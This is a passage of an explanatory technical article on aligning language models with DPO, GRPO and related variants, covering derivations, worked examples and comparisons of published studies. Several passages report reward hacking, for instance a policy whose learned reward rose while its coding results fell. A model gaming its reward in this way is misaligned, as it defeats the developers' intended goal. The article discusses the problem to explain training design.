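# Aligning language models without a reward model: offline DPO, online GRPO and their combination

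## What does it mean to align a language model without a reward model?

Alignment training adjusts a language model to give the answers that people want. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A model that predicts text well can still answer a question rudely or wrongly, and developers usually use alignment training to fix this. For several years, the standard method relied on a second neural network, the reward model, which scores answers in place of a human judge. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are two widely used methods that people often describe as doing without a reward model. That description is accurate for DPO, at least for the method itself, but for only some uses of GRPO.

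### The standard pipeline

The policy is the model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y, and training changes these probabilities. In the standard case, preference pairs guide the training. Each pair has two answers to the same prompt, one labeled preferred (or chosen) and the other dispreferred (or rejected). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer drafts a polite apology and proposes a new deadline. The dispreferred answer tells the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it.

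The pipeline built on such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages. Developers first fine-tune the pre-trained model on example answers, typically from human experts. They then train a reward model on preference pairs, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the study of human choice that turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

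Here r is the reward model's score, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and dispreferred answers, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the difference matters, so the scores have no natural zero. In the third stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

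$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The second term, the KL penalty, discourages the policy π_θ from moving away from a frozen reference model π_ref, normally the model produced by the first stage. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

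One reason for the penalty is that the reward model's training set is finite, while the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that as training goes on, the policy produces answers further and further from those the reward model has seen, so the scores become extrapolations.

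### Why developers want to drop the reward model

The most obvious reason to do without a reward model is to save memory. A PPO run of this kind needs the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model, any of which can be large. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), for example, describes a reward model for helpfulness with the same architecture as the reasoning model it introduces, plus a component that outputs a score.

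The pipeline also has a reputation for instability. In *Proximal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write that it is sensitive to noise in the reward and to how the value model is initialized, and that the reward model may be wrong about what people prefer. They are proposing a rival method that needs no reward model, but the complaint is common.

Another problem is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its training score without improving what the score was meant to measure, or even while making it worse. When DeepSeek's researchers trained a policy with their helpfulness reward model, the reward rose during training while the policy's results on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, declined.

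### Reward model, value model and source of the reward

Discussions of "reward-free" training often run together three components that do different jobs.

A reward model is a neural network that developers train on preference data to score answers. A value model predicts how much reward the policy will receive from a given point in an unfinished answer. PPO uses these predictions as a baseline rather than as rewards, so that the policy learns from how much better or worse than predicted an answer turned out. The reward comes from whatever scores the answer, which may be a reward model, a computer program or a table of human votes.

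DPO trains neither a reward model nor a value network. It trains the policy directly on pairs of responses in which the preferred one is already labelled, using a loss function that treats the policy's probabilities, relative to the reference model's, as an implicit reward.

GRPO removes only the value model. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, called rollouts, and GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the group's average. This average replaces the value model as the baseline. GRPO still needs something to score every rollout, because the average is computed from those rewards.

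*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to remove the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and hard to train when only the last token of an answer receives a reward. The published algorithm still lists reward models among its inputs. The researchers trained one from their 7-billion-parameter base model and used it to score 64 sampled answers per question. They presented GRPO as a natural fit for reward models, because reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same question and GRPO makes the same kind of comparison. In a variant with repeated rounds, they kept retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers.

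A year later the same company used GRPO with a rule-based reward to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone with no fine-tuning stage before it. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted scores, one for a correct answer and one for the right format. Over the run, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* says the developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. However, the example it documents comes from the helpfulness reward model, not from a learned scorer of mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* had reported that training with a learned scorer raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to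 51.7%. The case against learned rewards in mathematics is therefore about long and heavy optimisation, and does not show that they fail outright.

The finished DeepSeek-R1 also used reward models. Its first reinforcement learning stage used only rule-based rewards. The second used rules for reasoning prompts and two reward models for general prompts. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) interprets this order as deliberate, with learned rewards becoming feasible only once the model's reasoning was solid. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked reward hacking.

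GRPO therefore does not in itself remove the reward model, though people often say it does, probably because DeepSeek-R1 is better known than *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO also doesn't require verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check, although Liu and colleagues write that it and its relatives all do. *DeepSeekMath* is one counterexample. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) provide another in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, where they ran GRPO on everyday chat requests and scored the responses with a reward model trained on human preferences.

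| Training run | Reward model? | Value model? | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO in the standard pipeline | Yes | Yes | Learned score for human preference |
| DPO on recorded pairs | No | No | Labels on the pairs |
| GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* | Yes | No | Learned score for correctness |
| GRPO in Bhaskar and colleagues | Yes | No | Learned score for human preference |
| GRPO for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | No | No | Rules for correctness and format |

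Dropping the value model has its own benefits. DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on MATH and found PPO much worse at the default value of λ, which controls how much PPO relies on the value model's intermediate predictions. Raising λ to 1, which minimizes this reliance, brought PPO close to GRPO. Much of the stability credited to GRPO may therefore come from avoiding the errors of a poorly trained value model, whatever the source of the reward.

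### What can supply the score instead

Several kinds of score need no reward model. Most come from a verifier, a program that scores an answer by rule.

Answer matching is the simplest way to compute a reward without a reward model. DeepSeek-R1's training data included 26,000 mathematics questions with known answers. The policy had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a program gave a reward of 1 if it matched the known answer and 0 otherwise. The developers left out proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

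For code, program tests replace the reward model. The policy writes a solution to a competition problem, and the scorer runs it against hidden test cases to check its correctness and speed.

A format check tests only the answer's structure. DeepSeek-R1-Zero earned its format reward by putting its reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek later added a language score, the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language, because the model had been mixing English and Chinese. In a test on a smaller model, this score kept the language consistent but slightly worsened coding results.

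Scoring answers by their similarity to a reference answer suits tasks where many wordings are acceptable. BLEU, a long-established machine translation measure, scores a translation by its overlap with a human-written one. Zeng and colleagues describe BLEU as a way to evaluate finished models, but a developer can also compute it for each rollout and use it as a reward.

The last kind is a count of recorded human choices. If each listener on a panel has already picked the best of several options, the share who picked an option can serve as its reward, so there is no need to train a network to predict the choice. This works only if the policy's possible answers are few enough, or close enough to the recorded ones, for the counts to cover them.

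All of these are proxy rewards, which are measurable stand-ins for what people want. A policy can exploit a badly written rule, just as it can exploit a badly trained reward model.

Using a language model as a judge is a borderline case. The developer asks an existing model to judge one or two answers, so there is no new training on preference data and, in that sense, no reward model. But the score still comes from a neural network with its own systematic errors. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, lists three that researchers have found in such judges: a preference for answers from their own model family, for longer answers, and for whichever answer comes first. The judge also uses memory and computing time whenever it scores a rollout. DeepSeek's developers used the term "generative reward model" when they had DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model, compare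 answers with known solutions to select training data. Two of the three reasons for dropping the reward model, memory and reward hacking, apply almost as strongly to a judge, and a result obtained with a judge is weak evidence about training with rules.

A run that uses someone else's reward model more clearly counts as alignment with a reward model. Bhaskar and colleagues used a published reward model instead of training their own, but their run still depended on a learned scorer of human preference.

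### Where the answers come from

Offline, semi-online and online training differ in which model writes the training answers, and when. In offline training, the answers are fixed before training begins. They may come from a stronger model, a curated dataset or the policy itself before training. In online training, the current policy writes the answers as it trains. In semi-online training, a copy of the policy writes them, and the developer updates the copy from time to time to match the current policy. The more often the copy is updated, the closer the method is to online training, and if the copy is never updated, the training is offline.

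Even online training usually involves a small lag between generating answers and training on them. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the developers generated 8,192 answers per round and split them into 16 batches, one for each update. The last update in a round therefore used answers from a version of the policy that was 15 updates older.

The DPO loss can be used offline or online. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, but a developer can also sample new answers from the current policy, have something label the better and worse one, and apply the same loss. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports experiments with offline, semi-online and online DPO. Comparing offline DPO with online GRPO therefore changes at least two things, the loss and the source of the answers.

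Online DPO also requires a way to score new pairs, because they do not come with labels as recorded pairs do. Bhaskar and colleagues sampled their DPO pairs from the policy and used the same reward model as in their GRPO runs. So a training run may well include a reward model even though DPO itself does not require one.

### Preference and correctness

Most training without a reward model concerns mathematics or code, where the score records whether an answer is correct. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score is typically 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. In RLHF, the score represents human preference, which, unlike correctness, depends on the taste of the people choosing. They may split sixty to forty without either side being wrong.

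This distinction is separate from the one between learned scores and rules. The reward model in *DeepSeekMath* was a neural network, but its training labels came from checking whether answers were right. The paper's DPO pairs also came from a correctness rule, so "preferred" meant correct and involved no human preference.

Skill does not reliably carry over between verifiable tasks, such as mathematics, and non-verifiable ones, such as chat. On three chat benchmarks and one creative writing benchmark, models trained for mathematical reasoning scored 10 to 25 points lower on average than Bhaskar and colleagues' chat-trained models of similar size. The two groups differed in their prompts as well as their rewards, so the reward cannot account for the whole gap with certainty. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* also reports that training only on verifiable tasks, or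 only on non-verifiable ones, brought little benefit on the other kind and sometimes did harm.

Success with answer matching or program tests is thus only indirect evidence about aligning a model with human preferences. Counts of recorded human choices measure preference more directly and need no learned scorer, but they exist only for options people have already been shown.

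## How do DPO and GRPO turn comparisons into training updates?

DPO and GRPO both raise the log-probability of some answers and lower that of others. They differ in where the answers come from and in how much weight each answer gets in the update. DPO computes the weight with a formula derived from the RLHF objective, while GRPO computes it from the rewards in a group of newly sampled answers.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

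Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective of the standard pipeline. For one prompt x, its reward term and its KL penalty are both averages over the policy's own answers, so they combine into one:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

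$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution over answers if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

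The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence between π and π\*, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero, its minimum, only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*, the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a curt one with reference probability 0.6 and reward 0, and a polite one with reference probability 0.4 and reward 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the polite answer a probability of 0.64. With β = 0.5, the penalty is weaker and the probability rises to 0.83. Because the formula multiplies by the reference probability, an answer with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

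This formula is of little direct use for training. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The expression for the reward still contains the unknown Z(x), but Z(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the β log Z(x) terms cancel. In the example with β = 0.5, the remaining terms are about 0.37 for the polite answer and −0.63 for the curt one. Neither equals the true reward, but they differ by 1, just as the true rewards do.

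The last step is to put the policy in training, π_θ, in place of the unknown optimum π\* and to choose its parameters so that the recorded preferences become as likely as possible. This gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+)-\hat r(x,y^-)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

The DPO loss is the logistic loss that developers use to train an ordinary reward model, with the implicit reward r̂, which equals β log(π_θ/π_ref), in place of the reward model's score. Computing it requires four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model, but no sampling.

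Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this substitution does not restrict which preferences the method can represent. Two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. Each family of such functions has a member of the form β log(π/π_ref). The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two answers under the Plackett–Luce model, which generalizes Bradley–Terry.

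The derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy is flexible enough to reach π\*. In the intended recipe, both answers in each pair come from the reference model. When they come from somewhere else, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning a reference model on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch. Even then, a finite dataset constrains only the gap between the two answers in each recorded pair. The loss can therefore fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the dispreferred answer's likelihood falls faster. This problem is known as likelihood displacement.

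### What a DPO update does

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair moves the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-)-\hat r(x,y^+)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-|x)\big)\Big]$$

Each training step goes against the gradient, which raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the dispreferred one. The logistic factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the policy already separates the pair. If training starts from the reference model, all implicit rewards are zero at first and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 when the preferred answer leads by 2 points of implicit reward, and to 0.02 when it leads by 4. If the preferred answer trails by 2 points, the weight is 0.88.

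DPO's updates therefore come mostly from pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, while pairs it has already learned contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues reported that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. The weighting is a drawback when labels are wrong, because a mislabeled pair that the policy ranks sensibly gets a large weight.

DPO starts by giving every pair the same weight, whether the preferred answer is slightly better or far better, because the dataset records only which answer won.

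### The GRPO objective

A recent copy of the policy, π_old, writes the G rollouts in a group, and rollout i gets a reward r_i. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In practice, the denominator includes a small constant to prevent division by zero. When the reward is for the whole answer, every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, so good steps in a bad answer are penalized as much as the bad ones. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step separately with a learned reward model. In that variant, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards of the steps from that point on.

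The quantity to maximize is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in rollout i, and ρ is the probability ratio, the current policy's probability for a token divided by π_old's. The ratio corrects for changes in the policy since it generated the rollouts. D is the KL penalty at that token, measured against the reference model.

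Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. Suppose ε = 0.2 and π_old gave a token a probability of 0.10. The objective stops increasing once the probability rises above 0.12 if the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if it is negative. Because the formula takes a minimum, the limit applies only in the direction the advantage favors, so a probability that has moved the wrong way can still be corrected.

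Clipping matters more when developers make more updates from each round of rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per round, so the ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run made 16 updates per round, so the ratios could drift away from 1. When the ratio is 1, the reward part of the gradient is the advantage times the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over tokens and rollouts. GRPO then raises and lowers log-probabilities as DPO does, with the advantage as the weight.

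### A group of four rollouts

Suppose a prompt offers two options, and a panel of people has voted on them. The reward is the share of the panel that voted for the option the model chose, or −1 if the answer is malformed. Of four rollouts, one picks the option with 80% of the votes, two pick the option with 20%, and one is malformed. The mean reward is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.65.

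| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular option | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| Unpopular option | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Unpopular option | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Malformed | −1 | −1.05 | −1.61 |

This update makes the unpopular option slightly more likely, even though 80% of the panel rejected it, because the malformed rollout lowered the mean reward enough to give the two unpopular answers positive advantages. If the malformed rollout had instead picked the unpopular option, the mean would be 0.35 and the popular answer's advantage would be 1.73. Each unpopular answer would have an advantage of −0.58, so the update would make that option less likely even though its reward was the same.

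Adding a constant to all four rewards doesn't change GRPO's advantages, because subtracting the mean removes it. Multiplying all four rewards by ten doesn't change them either, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. DPO also removes prompt-level constants, because Z(x) cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's.

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group gives no reward signal, whether the answers are all excellent or all useless. Only the KL penalty, if there is one, still affects the policy. But nearly equal rewards can give large advantages. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a difference of one hundredth produces a larger push toward the best answer than the 0.8 in the table did. If the reward is noisy, that push could be mostly noise.

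### Changes in Dr. GRPO and DAPO

Two variants from 2025 keep the group comparison and change other parts of the objective. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced one of them, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), which removes two divisions.

GRPO divides each rollout's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is small when nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, so this division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. Without it, each advantage is the reward minus the group mean.

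Dr. GRPO also removes the original objective's division by answer length. With that division, each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. This can encourage the policy to write longer answers when it is wrong.

DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimisation), which Yu and colleagues released as a full training system, instead averages the loss over all the tokens in the batch, so every token counts equally and longer answers have more influence. According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), this token-level loss makes training more stable and is the standard GRPO loss in common software packages. A study that reports using "GRPO" may therefore have used DAPO's averaging.

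DAPO also uses separate upper and lower clipping limits, typically 0.28 and 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.10 can then reach 0.128, instead of 0.12, before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, so unlikely tokens can gain slightly more probability. Finally, DAPO discards groups in which all rewards are equal, since they provide no training signal, and samples new ones.

### Why the two β settings are not comparable

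DPO and GRPO papers both report a setting called β, which concerns distance from the reference model. The two methods use β differently, so giving it the same value in both does not make the constraint equally strong.

DPO β multiplies the log-probability ratios inside the loss, so it determines how far the policy has to move before the weight on a pair fades. For the preferred answer to lead by 2 points of implicit reward, its odds against the dispreferred answer must grow by a factor of about 55 over the reference model at β = 0.5, and by about 485 million at β = 0.1. Even the larger factor can come from modest changes per token, because the probability of a long answer is a product of hundreds of token probabilities. Still, a smaller DPO β lets the policy move much further.

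The trend does not hold at β = 0 in DPO. Every implicit reward is then zero regardless of the policy, so the loss is always −log σ(0) = log 2, or about 0.693. Because the loss is constant, its gradient is zero and the policy does not change.

In GRPO, β multiplies a separate penalty. Setting β to 0 removes the penalty, so the policy trains on reward alone and only clipping limits each round of updates. *DeepSeekMath* uses β = 0.04.

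DPO and GRPO also measure reward in different units. In DPO, the Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale, so one extra point of reward always multiplies the odds of being preferred by the same factor. In GRPO, the developer chooses the scale, and dividing by the standard deviation changes it for every group. In units of the original reward, the penalty's effective strength is β times the group's standard deviation. A β of 0.04 would amount to about 0.026 in the group of four above, and to less than 0.0003 in the group with nearly equal rewards.

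The two methods also measure drift from the reference model on different answers. GRPO computes its penalty on the policy's latest rollouts. DPO has no separate penalty, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO's constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. The DPO loss directly measures drift only on the recorded pairs.

### Is GRPO secretly a form of DPO?

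DPO and GRPO both build their updates from differences between a better answer and a worse one, and several researchers have therefore argued that the methods are more similar than they look. But each method weights these differences in its own way, which can change the policy that training produces.

*DeepSeekMath* puts both methods into a single formula. Each method's gradient is an average, over some source of answers, of the gradient of each token's log-probability multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is 1 for every token in ordinary fine-tuning, while DPO and GRPO each have their own. *DeepSeekMath* also tests whether the coefficient matters by comparing GRPO with a method that samples from the current policy, reinforces all correct answers equally and ignores wrong ones. GRPO did better on two benchmarks with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. However, the GRPO run used a learned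 reward model to judge correctness and the other run used a rule, so the coefficient may not explain the whole difference.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, made a stronger claim, which they put in their subtitle, "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO". They considered rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and left out the KL penalty. If a share p of a group is correct, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), and the advantages are

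$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

With 4 correct answers out of 16, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The positive and negative advantages have totals of equal size, about 6.9. The group's update therefore simplifies to √(p(1−p)) times the difference between the average gradient for the correct answers and the average gradient for the wrong ones, where p is the fraction of answers that are correct.

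DPO's gradient also has one term that pushes up the probability of a better answer and another that pushes down the probability of a worse one. Wu and colleagues called any loss with this kind of gradient "contrastive" and proved that both methods qualify. Their definition lets the coefficients on these terms vary between tokens and between methods, so the proof doesn't show that DPO and GRPO give the same updates. They also acknowledge the difference between offline and online training.

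They then used this view to attribute GRPO's success to the contrast between correct and wrong answers. The usual explanation is that a large group gives an accurate estimate of the average reward. Correct and wrong answers to the same prompt tend to push the policy's parameters in related directions, so subtracting one push from the other cancels some of the random variation. With the best coefficient, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² of its original value, where ρ here is the correlation between the two pushes. A correlation of 0.5 would remove a quarter of the variance, and 0.9 would remove about four fifths. This depends on a positive correlation, and Wu and colleagues accept that GRPO may work poorly for a model trained from scratch, whose samples would be close to random.

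### Training with two rollouts

If contrast is what matters, two rollouts should be enough. Wu and colleagues tested this with 2-GRPO. When one rollout is correct and the other wrong, their advantages are 1 and −1. When both are correct or both wrong, the advantages are 0 and the pair contributes nothing.

Two samples give a very poor estimate of an average, but the errors average out over many pairs. A correct rollout gets an advantage of 1 only if its partner is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, so its expected advantage is 1 − p. Similarly, a wrong rollout's expected advantage is −p. A very large group would give the same values without the division by the standard deviation. Without altering the formula, 2-GRPO therefore has the same average effect as removing that division, which is one of Dr. GRPO's two changes.

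The main experiments used mathematics problems and rewarded correct answers, so they did not measure human preference. Wu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They compared GRPO with groups of 2 and 16 rollouts on five benchmarks. Groups of 2 reached 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the rollouts and 21% of the training time. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH, accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set, rose from 47.2% to 75.2% with groups of 2 and to 75.9% with groups of 16. Training took 2.4 hours with groups of 2 and 9.3 hours with groups of 16.

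The average hides a small but fairly consistent loss. 2-GRPO had lower average accuracy than groups of 16 in 19 of 25 comparisons (five combinations of model and training set, each tested on five benchmarks), usually by less than 3 points. The runs also differed in more than group size. To keep 512 rollouts in each batch, Wu and colleagues used 256 prompts with 2 rollouts each instead of 32 prompts with 16 each, and raised the learning rate eightfold to match. In a longer run on MATH, the researchers replaced pairs that gave no signal with new samples, as DAPO does, and 2-GRPO then did better than groups of 16 in less time.

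Using only two rollouts may work poorly on hard prompts. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a pair of rollouts gives no signal about 90% of the time, compared with 44% for a group of 16. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends two rollouts mainly for success rates between 30% and 70%, and larger groups for hard problems. Wu and colleagues reply that with an equal budget, eight passes over a problem with 2 rollouts each are at least as likely to produce a correct answer as one pass with 16, provided that the policy does not get worse in between. That is true, but in their main comparison 2-GRPO had only an eighth as many attempts at each problem, because both versions went through the data ten times.

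The results on AIME 2025, a hard competition, are inconclusive. The distilled model solved 46.8% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts after 2-GRPO, and 56.4% after training with groups of 16. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH did better after 2-GRPO, solving 38.9% compared with 34.2% after training with groups of 16.

These experiments are good evidence that GRPO does not need large groups on moderately difficult mathematics problems. They are weaker evidence that GRPO is DPO, because Wu and colleagues did not train a model with DPO for comparison. Unlike DPO, even 2-GRPO does not reduce the weight on a mixed pair as the policy learns to separate the two answers.

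### Same differences, different weights

Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) made this link more exact in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*. They assumed binary rewards, no clipping, and a group of K rollouts with m correct and n wrong answers, at least one of each. They showed that the GRPO gradient is √(mn)/K times the average, over all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, of the correct answer's log-probability gradient minus the wrong answer's. The DPO gradient is also a sum of such differences, each weighted by βσ(−Δ), where Δ is the preferred answer's lead in implicit reward.

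In a group of four with one correct answer, there are three pairs, and GRPO gives each a weight of about 0.14, even if the policy already strongly favors the correct answer in one of them. DPO would give that pair a much smaller weight than the others. GRPO's updates also shrink as the policy improves, but for the prompt as a whole. As the policy gets nearly all of its rollouts right, √(mn)/K falls, and when it gets all of them right the signal disappears.

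Updates built from the same parts can point in different directions if the positive weights on those parts differ, so Truong and colleagues' theorem does not show in general that DPO keeps GRPO's "optimization direction", as they conclude it does. If one pair pushes a parameter up and another pushes it down by the same amount, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 raise the parameter, and swapping the weights lowers it. The theorem also compares the methods on the same pairs, but offline DPO and online GRPO train on different answers, so even identical weights would not give identical training.

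Experiments by Truong and colleagues give some reason for caution. The task was multi-step question answering with tools, and GPT-4o provided the reward by judging whether the final answer was correct. A version of DPO applied to whole attempts scored lower than Flow-GRPO, a GRPO method for such tasks, on all four benchmarks in this comparison. On AIME 2024, for example, it scored 30%, compared with 40% for Flow-GRPO. Their final method did beat Flow-GRPO, but it also compares intermediate steps and gives difficult pairs more weight.

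Gaikwad (2025) argues against equivalence in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, which classifies 33 training objectives. He counts two objectives as equivalent if they imply the same ordering of answers and the same best decisions, even if their gradients differ. One of his conditions is that an objective must weight all pairs for a given prompt equally, regardless of which other answers are present. By this test, nine other methods reduce to the same form as DPO, but GRPO does not.

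His counterexample uses four answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only the best two, GRPO gives them advantages of 1 and −1, a gap of 2. If the group contains all four, the gap between the same two answers falls to about 0.9, although their rewards have not changed. In DPO, adding other answers to the batch does not change the gap between the implicit rewards of a given pair.

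This is consistent with Truong and colleagues, whose weight √(mn)/K also depends on the rest of the group. Gaikwad cites Wu and colleagues as consistent with his result too. Gaikwad's example depends on dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, as in Dr. GRPO, the gap is 0.4 in both groups. The group mean would still affect each answer's own advantage, as it did for the unpopular answers in the group of four.

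Gaikwad's example uses graded rewards, whereas Wu and colleagues and Truong and colleagues assume binary ones. The pairwise form survives this change. For any rewards, and again without clipping, length division or a KL penalty, the GRPO gradient for a group is

$$\frac{1}{G^2\,\mathrm{std}(r)}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j|x)\big)$$

Each pair now counts in proportion to the gap between its rewards. In the group of four with the malformed answer, the six gaps are 0.6, 0.6, 1.8, 0, 1.2 and 1.2. The three pairs that include the malformed answer make up 78% of the total, so most of the update trains the policy to answer in the right format, and only 22% concerns which option people prefer. DPO on the same answers would start with equal weights on the five pairs that have a winner, so 60% of its initial weight would go to format and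 40% to preference.

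## How are the two methods compared, and what did one direct test find?

Only experiments can show whether DPO or GRPO produces the better model, and most published experiments reward correct answers. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) measured human preference instead, without training a reward model. They compared DPO, GRPO, and GRPO followed by DPO on one task, adjusting a loudspeaker's sound in response to requests such as "make it warmer".

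In one direct test, the GRPO models almost always answered in the required format, while many of the DPO models did not. A model that combined the two methods scored highest. Both findings are useful, but each has more than one possible explanation, for reasons that apply to most comparisons of training methods.

### Turning a request into two coordinates

An equalizer sets the balance between bass, midrange and treble. The researchers, from Aalborg University and the audio company Bang & Olufsen, used the company's Beosonic control, a square on which the listener picks a point. Both coordinates run from −6 to 6. Moving right boosts the bass and treble and lowers the midrange, while moving down boosts the bass and lowers the treble. The model must answer each request with a coordinate pair such as [1.5, −3.2]. A reply that contains ordinary conversation or a broken pair instead is malformed,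 and the equalizer cannot use it.

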